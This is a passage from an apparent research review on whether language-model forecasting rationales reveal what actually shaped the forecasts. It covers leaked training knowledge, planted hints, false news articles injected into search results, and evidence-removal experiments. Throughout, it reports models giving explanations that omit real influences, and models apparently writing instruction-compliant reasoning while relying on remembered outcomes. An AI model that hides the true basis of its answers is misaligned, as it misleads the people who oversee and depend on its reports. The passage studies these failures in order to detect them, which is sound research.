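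Cao and colleagues provide a counterexample. They tested GPT-5.4 on 90 Polymarket questions that resolved in May 2026, and their search-based agent became markedly less accurate at the lowest setting for reasoning effort. Their other system, which computes the probability from stated factors, was fairly stable. An agent that reasons less may also search differently, so the loss could come from worse evidence as well as from less thought about it. In a search-based agent, the reasoning determines which articles the model reads, and forcing an answer at the start would miss that influence.

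### Errors that precede the reasoning

When Sarfati and colleagues force an answer, the model has already processed the question and the news articles, so the forecast can be fixed before the reasoning and still depend heavily on the evidence. Forced answering therefore doesn't refute an analyst's diagnosis that the model gave too much weight to a rumour. The model may have done so while reading the prompt, and then repeated the mistake in its rationale.

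*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found a weakness of this sort in how models judge sources. The study tested three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B with reasoning switched on and off. The way a source presented its methods affected how much the models trusted it, but impossible statistics made almost no difference. On its trust index, impossible and valid statistics scored within 0.03 of each other for every model with or without reasoning, so reasoning neither introduced the weakness nor corrected it.

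An analyst who suspects such an error has to change the evidence itself. Sarfati and colleagues also did this, removing real articles and adding false ones, and used probes to track the effect. Forcing the model to answer both before and after the change would then show whether the evidence affected the answer before the model wrote any reasoning.

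## Influences on the forecast that the rationale leaves out

A rationale can omit something that influenced the forecast. Researchers study these omissions by introducing an influence deliberately, or inferring one from the pattern of answers, and then checking whether the rationale mentions it.

### Forecasting events the model has already seen

A language model's training data end at a date called its cutoff. Events from before the cutoff make convenient test questions because their outcomes are known, but the model may remember those outcomes. A common workaround is to tell the model to use only what people knew at some date before the event.

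Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether models can disregard what they know when told to. They gave nine models 477 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments and told them to ignore everything after 1 January 2023. Of these, 201 had resolved before the models' earliest training cutoff (April 2024), so all nine models had probably seen the outcomes. The other 276 were meant to have resolved after the latest cutoff (January 2025), so that no model could have seen their outcomes.

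If the instruction worked and the two sets of questions were equally hard, the models should have done about equally well on both. Without the instruction, they did much better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of that gap in Brier score. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models learn heavily reported events more thoroughly.

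The written reasoning showed almost no sign of this. GPT-4o checked the reasoning on the older questions for facts from after the instructed date and found none in 98.8% of traces from the three models specially trained in reasoning and 98.2% of those from the other six. Yet the gap was 0.097 for the reasoning-trained models and 0.067 for the others. The flagged traces are far too rare to explain it. Even if every one had improved a Brier score from the worst possible (1) to perfect (0), the flagged 1.2% would account for only 0.012 of the 0.097.

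Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning teaches models to write compliant reasoning while steering towards an answer they already remember. But the three reasoning-trained models may just remember more. Their traces were also only 0.6 percentage points cleaner.

The gap is also an average, so it doesn't identify which forecasts relied on memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024 at 0.04, after writing that history suggested roughly 10% to 20% as a starting point. Memory may have lowered the number, but a sensible forecaster could also have said 0.04. In another of the paper's examples, the influence appears in the rationale, where a careful reader would catch it. Asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1.00 and wrote that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified,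 which they did only after the instructed date.

### Whether the later questions were harder

The gap could also have arisen because the later questions were harder. Metaculus forecasters found the two sets about equally difficult. Their predictions from each question's first two weeks had Brier scores of 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the later ones. The paper compares this difference of 0.011 with a gap of 0.13 for the models. That figure probably comes from runs without the instruction, since the gaps with it were between 0.06 and 0.10, but even those are several times the human difference. However, people could follow the news on every question, while the models' knowledge stopped at a fixed date, so questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for the models.

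A better test compares models with different training cutoffs. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered most or all of late 2024, while GPT-5.1's ended in September. On the same questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204. On questions that neither had seen, GPT-5.1 did better, scoring 0.21 to DeepSeek's 0.23, so DeepSeek isn't the better forecaster in general. Each model's scores also worsened sharply around its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. If later questions were simply harder, both models should have got worse at the same time.

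This is good evidence against difficulty as the main explanation, but it comes from two models and three months of questions, with no reported margin of error. The models differ in more than their cutoffs, and DeepSeek might be better at the subjects that came up that autumn. The comparison also can't separate remembering an outcome from remembering the weeks leading up to it. Either would break the instruction, but only remembering the outcome means the model already had the answer.

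The sorting of questions was also imperfect. The paper presents a question about a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by 1 January 2025 as unseen, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning cited a report from November 2024. If the later set contains more such questions, the true gap is probably larger than the reported one.

Douven (2026) found a similar effect of training data in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, which tested 15 models on 254 questions from the prediction site Manifold. The apparent advantage of large commercial models over small ones fell from 35.8% to 8.9% on questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff.

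### Counting only the leaks that appear in the text

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, looked in the rationale itself for information from after the forecast's cutoff date. They split each rationale into separate claims, found out when each became public, and reran the model with different subsets of the claims to estimate how much each one moved the forecast. When models were told to respect the cutoff date, claims from after that date accounted for between 1.0% and 5.2% of the total estimated influence on the forecast, depending on the model.

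The method can't count knowledge that the model used without writing it down, so its results are less reassuring than they sound. When the models also reviewed their own claims for violations, the leaked share in the worst of the three fell from 5.2% to 1.6%, but its accuracy (one minus the Brier score) fell only from 80.5% to 79.9%. Either the leaked claims had hardly helped, or the model kept using the same knowledge without stating it. The review had a larger effect when the task was to rank stocks for the first half of 2020 using only what was known in December 2019. The model's score fell from 0.704 to 0.602, so stated leaks can matter a great deal when the permitted evidence is poor.

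Forecasts based on memorized outcomes are right more often than wrong, but they still distort the study of errors. To guard against hindsight, an analyst may compare the rationales of good and bad forecasts and find that the good ones cite more historical base rates. If the model had memorized those outcomes, the base rates were not why its forecasts were good.

### Hints that change the answer

Most evidence on unstated influences comes from multiple-choice questions. The experimenter asks the model a question, then asks it again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint was probably the cause, and the experimenter checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

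Turpin and colleagues established the approach in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they biased prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority, and models' answers shifted while their reasoning did not mention the bias. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

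Newer tests have found higher rates. Young used the same six categories of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found 10,276 cases in which a text hint had changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate varied a lot with the kind of hint and only slightly with model size.

| Content of the hint | Cases | Acknowledged |
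|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in this test, nearly double its earlier figure. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a more generous definition of acknowledgement, so the increase doesn't show that models have become much more likely to disclose hints since 2025. Classifying the same responses differently raised the overall acknowledgement rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

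Whether an analyst finds an influence also depends on whether they read the reasoning trace or only the final answer. In a rougher keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar split among 10,506 cases from 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of them, only the trace acknowledged the hint, and in 11.8%, neither the trace nor the answer did. An analyst who sees only a forecaster's published comment would therefore miss most of the influences disclosed in the trace.

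Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models, including closed ones, and found that they mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of trials. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures aren't comparable with Young's because they include trials in which the hint had no effect, so there was little reason to mention it. When asked afterwards, the models answered in 99.4% of trials that they had noticed the hint. But the hint was still in the conversation, so they may have noticed it only when asked.

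Telling models to disclose influences doesn't solve the problem. When Mehta told models to report any hints, all of them did, but they also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. The true rate of false reports may be lower, because reports were identified by searching for words such as "hint", which could also match a statement that there were no hints.

### Influences that arrive with the search results

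Forecasting agents get much of their information from searches, and models may be less likely to disclose the influence of search results than that of text in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, by giving them clues about a user's preferences, such as political leanings. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. Some clues were plain summaries, and others were raw emails or browsing histories from which the model had to infer the preference.

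All 15 models were less likely to write that they were tailoring the answer when the clue came from a tool or when it was raw material. Answers that followed the preference without saying so were also more common with tools, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Telling models to attribute information to its source narrowed this difference for seven models and widened it for four.

Some of the answers that matched a user's preference without mentioning it may have matched by chance. Answers matched the preference in 43% to 58% of eligible cases, and each preference had two opposing sides, so a model that ignored the clue could still have given the matching answer. The clues also concerned what a user would like to hear, whereas a news article is evidence that a forecaster is supposed to use and cite. The result is a reason to run the same test on retrieved news, but it doesn't show how often forecast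 rationales leave out an influence.

### Opposite questions, same answer

A model's answers can also reveal an unstated influence when no hint has been planted. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". Answering Yes to both or No to both is a contradiction.

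When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered No and gave the rationale that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often also answered No, with the rationale that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either rationale might seem plausible alone, but together they suggest that something other than geography determined the answers.

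The researchers counted a pair only if the model was much less accurate on one version than on the other, and if the errors matched its general lean towards Yes or No on that type of question. By this strict standard, the rate among the models tested, all now old, was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini but much lower for the two better models, at 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

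Different wording may also lead the model to recall different facts, so the text could accurately report what it recalled. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this but favour post-hoc justification, partly because probes could predict some of the lean before the reasoning began. In some pairs, the model gave the same film different release dates, depending on which date supported its answer. An analyst who read one of those rationales would record a factual error, though the answer may have led the model to give the wrong date. The researchers warn against using their list of such patterns as a formal taxonomy because the categories overlap.

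### Whether planted hints are a fair test

One objection to the hint experiments is that they are artificial. People preparing a forecast don't insert a line saying that a Stanford professor favours option B. A model can also follow such a hint without any reasoning, which makes the hint easy to leave out of the rationale. An influence that takes several steps to work through may be harder to omit.

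*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) changed realistic details in job, loan and university applications instead of planting answers. In one pair, two loan applications had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing its debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision differed within a pair, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of responses.

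Unstated influences can therefore occur without artificial hints, although the effects were small, mostly two to six percentage points. Models cited many of the other details that affected their decisions. Sampling noise can flip a borderline decision, so the average effect doesn't prove that religion decided any particular application.

Zaman and Srivastava's (2025) *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* makes a different objection, that a rationale can be incomplete without being unfaithful, because no short text can list everything that affected an answer. When they sampled many responses from small models, the chance that at least one of 16 mentioned the professor's hint reached nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra samples barely raised this chance when the hint was in metadata or visual markings.

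A model that mentions a hint in only 13% of its responses will mention it at least once in 16 tries about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶), so the 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can affect the answer partly through reasoning that never mentions it, as when the hint changes the argument and the argument changes the answer. The written argument is then a real cause of the error, but an analyst reading it won't learn that the hint shaped it. Researchers still disagree about how best to measure faithfulness, but an omission hides the cause from someone reading a single rationale whether it counts as unfaithful or merely incomplete.

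### Error counts favour the causes that models mention

If researchers draw their categories of error from reading rationales, they will miss any cause the rationales never mention. When a cause does have a category, its count depends on both how often it produces errors and how often models mention it. Suppose a model made 100 errors because it stuck to its earlier answer and another 100 because it used a leaked answer key. At the rates of mention Young reports, a reader would find about 36 of the first kind and 79 of the second, and would conclude that leaked keys caused more than twice as many errors.

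The other 85 errors still appear in the table. A labeller who must name a cause will choose one that is in the text, just as a reader of the rejected loan application would blame too much concern about debt. The counts for stated causes therefore include errors that had other causes. Labels that a reader can check against outside records, such as "missing context", are less exposed to this bias.

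To correct the counts, analysts would have to divide each one by the rate at which models mention that cause when it influences a forecast. Nobody has measured these rates for forecasts, and they vary too much to take from other tasks. In Young's test, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged 16.7% of hints about an earlier answer, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged 98.1% of hints about an illicit answer key. No correction can recover a cause that models never mention, because its count is zero however often it influences forecasts.

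## Experiments that change one input at a time

Anyone who still has the prompt can test a diagnosis such as "the model relied too heavily on a rumour" by deleting the rumour and running the model again. Changing the input in this way is called input perturbation, and a perturbation that removes a piece of evidence is called evidence ablation. The method resembles policy capturing, but uses edited prompts instead of invented cases.

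### From a diagnosis to a test

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from outside forecasting. Gemma-3-27B's explanation of a script gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", so the model may have based the range on the names without working through the arithmetic. If so, renaming the parameters should remove the error, so the researchers changed the names to "a" and "b" and left everything else alone. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses to the original prompt and in 1 of 30 to the edited one.

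For a forecast, the procedure would be:

1. Turn the diagnosis into a prediction about a specific edit. If the rumour raised the forecast, deleting it should lower the forecast.
2. Make that edit and change nothing else.
3. Run both versions many times, each time in a fresh conversation.
4. Compare the difference between the two average forecasts with the difference that two batches of the same prompt would show by chance.
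5. Read the rationales from both batches and check whether they mention the edited item, and whether the argument changed along with the number.

An experiment meant to change one input can easily change another by accident. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compares a model's forecasts on the same question with and without a news snippet. But the prompt also states today's date, which is the question's date in the version without the snippet and the snippet's publication date in the version with it. The forecast could move because of the news or because the deadline is closer. Adding a version with the later date and no news would separate the two effects.

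Adding an article also makes the prompt longer and gives the model more material on the topic. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, used neutral articles to measure this side effect. They tested three forecasting systems built on small open models, using 500 resolved yes-or-no questions. In the system based on Qwen2.5-7B, rerunning the same question moved 12% of forecasts across 0.5. Of the forecasts that had been below 0.5, 30% rose above it when five neutral articles were added. Five articles slanted towards Yes raised the average probability by 0.215, while the neutral ones raised it by 0.036, so the slant accounts for about 0.18 of the increase.

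### Removing one article

Sarfati and colleagues used evidence ablation on their 8-billion-parameter forecaster. They took 354 questions with news articles in the prompt, removed one article at a time, and ran every version three times. This gave 1,303 question-article pairs. For each pair, they compared the average stated confidence with and without the article and measured how much the reasoning text changed.

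The text score averaged two similarity measures, one based on shared words and one on matching character sequences. Reasoning varies between runs even when the input is the same, so the researchers first measured how similar the three original traces were to each other. They counted the text as changed if the traces written without the article were less similar to the originals than the originals were to each other.

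The change in the text and the change in the forecast had a rank correlation of only 0.215. The forecast moved by more than 0.05 in 460 pairs, and in 107 of those (23%) the text showed no change beyond noise. Sarfati and colleagues call this "stealth influence", meaning that the article affected the forecast but the reasoning did not show it.

Word and character overlap is a crude way to look for such a sign. Changing "likely" to "unlikely" reverses a sentence's meaning but hardly affects its score, while a paraphrase of the same argument can score as a large change. The researchers also renumbered the remaining articles after each removal, so a trace that had cited "Article 4" might now cite "Article 3", which counts as a change in the text even if the argument is identical. It would be more useful to know whether the original reasoning mentioned the article that mattered, but the researchers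 recorded this without giving results for it.

The forecast measure can also miss a change in the answer, because it compares only the stated confidence. If removing an article changes the answer but not the confidence, the recorded change is zero.

### How much of a shift is noise

Three runs are very few. Suppose that single runs of the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.10. The difference between two three-run averages then has a standard error of

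√(0.10²/3 + 0.10²/3) ≈ 0.082.

If the noise follows a bell curve, two batches of an unchanged prompt will differ by more than 0.05 about 54% of the time. With thirty runs per batch, the standard error is 0.026, and a difference of more than 0.05 occurs by chance only about 5% of the time.

Sarfati and colleagues don't report how much confidence varies between runs of the same prompt, but a standard deviation of 0.10 is plausible for a model of this size. Lu and Zhang ran their Qwen system twice on each question, taking the median of five samples each time, and the two medians differed by 0.06 on average. If the noise is normally distributed, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.10 for a single sample. This is only a rough guide, because Lu and Zhang used a different model and a different kind of question.

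In the article-removal experiment, 460 pairs (35%) moved by more than 0.05. A fairly noisy model, with a single-run standard deviation of 0.066, would produce about that many even if no article had any effect. Some of the effects are surely real, since this model is far more accurate when an article contains the answer, but we can't tell how many from the published figures. The researchers listed among their expectations that the shifts should be distinguishable from ordinary variation between runs. The paper reports no test of this for the forecasts, although the three control runs per question would have allowed one.

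Noise in the forecasts probably inflates the 23%. If confidence is higher in one batch than in another by chance, the argument may not change with it, and the pair then looks like a case of silent influence. Random error in either measure also tends to pull the correlation towards zero. All the articles for a question share the same three control runs, so if those runs are unusually confident, every article can look influential.

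Noise in the text measure has the opposite effect. If removing an article had no effect on the text, the score would still be above the "no change" line about half the time, so some silent influences probably count as visible. The true share could be higher or lower than 23%, and finding out would take more runs and a better text measure.

### Adding a false article

In a second experiment, Sarfati and colleagues added evidence instead of removing it. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions, then judged whether the forecaster's reasoning cited the article and whether the forecaster accepted its false evidence. The forecaster cited the article and accepted the evidence on 81.2% of questions. It mentioned the article but resisted the evidence on 14.7%. It accepted the evidence without mentioning the article on only 2.5%, or 12 questions.

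The two experiments measure different things, which may explain why the rationales look far more honest after an insertion than after a removal. For an inserted article, the judge only had to find a mention of it in one of the three runs. After a removal, the model has no article to mention, and it is unlikely to write that it would have been more confident if it had seen one more report. It may have openly cited the article in the original run, but the overlap score doesn't directly measure that.

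The articles also differed. Claude wrote each false article to mislead the forecaster on a particular question, so it made a strong, relevant claim that was easy to cite. A real article may only repeat what the others say or slightly strengthen an argument the forecaster would have made anyway. The percentages also have different bases. The 23% covers only pairs in which the forecast moved. The forecaster failed to mention the false article on 2.9% of the questions where it adopted that article.

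I think this means models disclose striking evidence more reliably than background evidence, though neither experiment tested that directly. If so, it is mildly good news for analysts, since a rumour that determines a forecast is usually striking.

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) is a larger study with newer models and better controls. It gave five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, questions about share prices and questions from prediction markets, with a false news report at the top of five retrieved passages. The report reversed 82% of the share forecasts and 74% of the prediction-market forecasts that had pointed the other way. A plain re-run reversed 17% of the share forecasts. The study also put a genuine article that the system had not retrieved in the same position. This article changed the decision (up, down or too small to act on) in 22% of runs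 on shares, compared with 64% for the false report. Most of the effect therefore came from what the report claimed.

Zhang and Stadie then had Gemini 3.7 Flash read the rationales. In systems that searched once, 95% of the share forecasts gave the invented event as their reason, and only 6% questioned whether it had happened. But the report had changed the decision in only 60% of those forecasts. So in at least a third of them, the rationale cited the false event even though the model made the same decision without it. The event may still have affected the size of the forecast, but an analyst who relied on the rationale and blamed the event for the wrong direction would be mistaken.

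The same study also tested 41 share questions with two inserted false reports that pointed in opposite directions. The rationale noted the conflict in 83% of cases, but none of the 614 rationales hedged on the direction. Someone reading about conflicting evidence would expect a more cautious forecast, but the forecasts were bolder. The proportion too small to act on fell from 68% with no false reports to 31% with two contradictory ones.

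### Detecting the influence from activations

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether one of their probes, which they describe as a "lie detector", could pick up influences that the written reasoning left out. Across 1,792 cases from both experiments, the sizes of the probe's shift and the forecast's shift had a rank correlation of 0.565, and the two shifts were in the same direction 83.6% of the time. In the 107 cases where removing an article changed the forecast but not the written reasoning, the shifts were in the same direction 78.5% of the time.

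The comparison with the text's correlation of 0.215 is uneven because that figure covers only removed articles. The false articles probably had larger and more consistent effects, which would make a high correlation easier to get. We should also expect the probe's output to correlate with the model's stated confidence, because the researchers trained the probe to predict whether the answer was right, and stated confidence is the model's own estimate of the same thing.

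Sampling noise is another problem. If the probe reads activations from the same runs that produced the stated confidence, a run that is more confident by chance will probably raise both the probe's reading and the stated confidence. The probe can then agree with the direction of a shift that the article did not cause. The researchers found that the probe moved less in the silent cases than in other cases with nearly the same forecast shift (0.065 against 0.088), and inferred that the model processes the two differently. But the probe would also move less if more of the silent shifts were noise.

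Even a perfect probe of this kind would not by itself find an unstated influence, because it gives only one number per run, which doesn't identify the article responsible. The researchers knew which article mattered because they had removed it.

Tools that produce richer descriptions of activations have not yet solved this. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked how likely the edit was to change a specified behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of three tools for reading the model's activations than with the transcript alone. In cases where the edited feature did cause the behaviour, one tool's output included this fact only 0.6% of the time. The test used ordinary chat and agent tasks, not forecasts, but the results are a reason to run the edited prompt instead of trying to infer its effect.

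### Six changes to one merger

*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* applies the method to a specialised forecaster. The researchers took one announced deal, edited its context by hand in six ways, and averaged five predictions for each version.

| Added to the deal's context | Forecast | Reported change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 82% | |
| ISS, which advises shareholders on votes, recommends the deal | 88% | +5 |
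| ISS recommends against the deal | 73% | −9 |
| A major shareholder supports it | 87% | +4 |
| A major shareholder opposes it | 54% | −28 |
| The bidder raises its offer by 10% | 91% | +9 |
| Rumours of financing concerns | 81% | −1 |

(Rounding explains why some changes differ by a point from the forecasts shown.)

The researchers note that every forecast moved in the expected direction, but that claim is too strong for the financing rumours, where the forecast fell by only 1 point. Even if single predictions had a standard deviation of only 3 points, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, so this fall is no evidence of an effect. The 28-point drop after a major shareholder's opposition is far too large to dismiss as random variation.

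If this deal had later failed and an analyst had blamed the model for overreacting to financing rumours, the table would be evidence against that diagnosis. But it wouldn't show that the model responds sensibly to rumours in general. The model's long context included a research agent's report on financing, which may have outweighed the rumour. A deal with weaker financing could give a different result.

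The table also covers only the forecast, and the study doesn't say whether the system's reports for the edited versions mentioned the new fact or how much importance they gave it. If a report discussed the financing rumours at length but the forecast barely changed, it could mislead an analyst about how much the rumours affected the forecast.

### Comparing the effect with the explanation

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to make that comparison for multiple-choice questions. A second model lists the concepts in a question, such as a patient's symptoms or age, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The researchers collect 50 responses to each version and calculate two figures for every concept.

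One is the measured effect, which is how far the model's answers shift when the concept changes. If *P* is the share of responses giving each answer originally and *P′* the share after the edit, the shift is

Σ *P′* log(*P′*/*P*),

summed over the possible answers and averaged over the edits. It is zero if the shares stay the same. If they go from 80% and 20% to 50% and 50%, it is about 0.22. The other figure is the effect that the explanations imply, measured by how often they present the concept as an influence on the answer. Matton and colleagues define faithfulness as the correlation between the two figures across the concepts in a question.

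One medical question described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food, and asked for the best long-term treatment. These are some of the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Concept | Measured effect | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

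The model never cited the concept with the largest effect as a reason, but it almost always cited two with much smaller effects. An analyst who had only the explanations would have looked for the cause among the wrong concepts. Faithfulness on this question was −0.27, with a wide 90% interval (−0.75 to 0.22). Across 30 medical questions, it was 0.30 for Claude, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-3.5, again with wide intervals. The method matters more than the scores because all three models are now old.

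Nobody appears to have applied this method to forecast rationales, but adapting it would be simple. The formula above ignores direction, so a forecasting study should use the change in the average probability instead. Suppose that deleting a governor's hint about interest rates lowers a forecast from 0.62 to 0.30, but only 10% of the original rationales mention the hint. Then the hint strongly influences the forecast, and most rationales omit it. If 95% of the rationales cite an inflation report, but deleting it only lowers the forecast from 0.62 to 0.61, the report has little effect despite being cited so often.

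Whether an explanation mentions a factor is still a rough measure of how much importance it assigns to that factor. "The inflation report matters slightly" and "the inflation report is decisive" both count as mentions. A forecasting study could ask the model to state how many points each factor added, then compare those figures with the measured shifts in the forecast.

### When two articles report the same fact

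Removing one item at a time can miss an item's influence if another item carries the same information. Suppose two articles report the same poll, and a model gives 0.70 if it sees either or both of them and 0.40 if it sees neither. Removing either article alone leaves the forecast at 0.70, while removing both lowers it by 30 percentage points. A researcher who only removed one article at a time would wrongly conclude that the poll had no influence.

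One remedy is to remove all the articles that report the fact at once. Sarfati and colleagues included a version of each question with no articles. If removing everything moves the forecast much further than the single removals do together, some of the articles probably duplicate each other. Sarfati and colleagues don't report that comparison.

Another remedy is the Shapley value, which Zhang and colleagues used to estimate how much each claim in a rationale moved the forecast. It is the average change from adding an item, taken over every order in which the items could be added. In the example, the first poll article adds 0.30 if it comes before the second and nothing if it comes after, so its value is 0.15. The second article also gets 0.15, and the two values add up to the full 0.30. The drawback is that the method requires many forecasts. Five articles have 32 subsets, so running each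 subset thirty times would take 960 forecasts for a single question. Zhang and colleagues used an approximation that needs fewer subsets.

Duplicates are a bigger problem for agents that search, because a later query may find a report that an earlier one missed, or another account of the same event. A system that searched once found Zhang and Stadie's false report without help in 17% of runs on share questions. Their versions of two multi-agent systems, AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok forecaster, found it in 88% and 90%. Deleting an article from one set of search results may therefore leave its content in the forecast. The researcher has to delete it from the archive the agent searches, along with any other reports of the same fact.

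Each article also has less influence when the model reads more. The false report changed 60% of decisions in the single-search system, where it was one of five passages, and 39% in the AIA system, where it was one of about 22 for an agent. An effect measured with a short prompt may be smaller for an agent that reads much more.

*LEAP* (2026) avoids part of the problem by having a model judge each item separately and combining the judgments with a Bayesian formula. A user can then delete one item and recompute the forecast without the sampling noise of a new run. The model's judgment of each item still needs explaining, as do the multipliers in Cao and colleagues' formula. Judging items separately also makes it harder to notice when two of them report the same poll, so the system could count that poll twice unless the formula allows for it.

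### Testing "overweighted recent headlines"

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.70 that a central bank will raise its rate in July, and the bank leaves the rate unchanged. The prompt began with three headlines from the past week predicting a rise, followed by two articles, each a month old, in which the bank's officials favoured waiting. The rationale cites the headlines, and an analyst writes "overweighted recent headlines", an instance of the recency-bias label that Karkar and Chopra used.

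That label is correct only if the headlines raised the forecast, did so because they were recent, and deserved less weight. Here are invented results from thirty runs of each version, with a single-run standard deviation of 0.10.

| Version | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.70 |
| Content: neutral headlines with the same dates | 0.45 |
| Date: headlines and older articles exchange dates | 0.68 |
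| Order: headlines moved from first to last | 0.54 |
| Source: headlines credited to an anonymous blog, not a news agency | 0.69 |

Changing the headlines' content so that they no longer predict a rise lowers the forecast by 0.25, which supports the first claim. If the forecast had stayed near 0.70, the label would be wrong whatever the other versions showed.

Changing the date directly tests for recency. A model that gives more weight to recent news should lower its forecast when the officials' comments become the newest items. The forecast falls by only 0.02, which is within the noise, so this result counts against the recency label.

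The headlines were both the newest items and the first ones the model read. Moving them to the end lowers the forecast by 0.16 with their dates unchanged, which suggests that the model gave them more weight because it read them first. Such an effect is plausible, since *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that models' summaries of several news articles stay closest to the first one. When Zhang and Stadie swapped two contradictory reports, the forecast followed a report about nine percentage points more often when it came first. Lu and Zhang found a larger gap, with an average shift of 0.26 when a slanted article ranked first and 0.08 when the highest-ranked slanted article was between seventh and twentieth. But they didn't move the articles, which the search tool ranked by similarity to the question, so the first article was also likely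 to be the most relevant.

The source makes no difference to the forecast in this example. That is not evidence about recency, but it suggests a separate fault, since a forecaster should usually trust a news agency more than an anonymous blog. Lu and Zhang found this pattern with real forecasts. The same slanted articles raised the average probability by 0.215 when the label named a major news agency, 0.212 when it named an obscure site and 0.214 when it named a common outlet. They concluded that the forecaster ignores the publisher. However, their system summarises the articles before forecasting, and the summaries may have dropped the publisher's name.

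On these results, "gave too much weight to the first articles it read" would be a better label than "overweighted recent headlines". With four comparisons, though, there is up to a 19% chance that noise alone moves at least one by more than 0.05. The effect of one change may also depend on another. For example, dates may matter only when the headlines come first. Testing every combination of the four changes takes 16 versions, or 480 runs at thirty each, which is practical for one important miss but probably not for a hundred.

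The edited prompts also have to make sense. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of dates by adding invented publication dates to search results without changing the text. They had seven older models rank the passages by relevance, and all seven moved passages with newer dates up the list. But the passage that had ranked first was dated 1926, which is impossible for text from the web, and a model might rank it lower for that reason. Exchanging dates a few weeks apart, as in the central bank example, is less strange, but it could still leave an official commenting on inflation figures that had not yet come out. The researcher would have to check the text for such contradictions.

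None of these versions tests the claim that the headlines deserved less weight. A good forecaster also responds to news, and newer statements from a central bank often do replace older ones. Zhang and Stadie's false reports were written without any way of knowing which way a share would move, yet the models followed them whether they were right or wrong. Accuracy on share questions rose from 46% to 86% when a report happened to point in the right direction, and fell from 50% to 15% when it pointed in the wrong one.

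To test for overweighting, a researcher needs many resolved questions with similar headlines. If the model's forecasts on them average 0.70 and the bank raises its rate 45% of the time, the forecasts are too high. If removing the headlines also brings the forecasts closer to the outcomes, the headlines probably deserved less weight. If the bank raises its rate 70% of the time, the model gave the headlines about the right weight, and July was one of the three in ten cases in which the bank does not raise its rate.

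## How well tests of rationales work, and what readers can still predict from them

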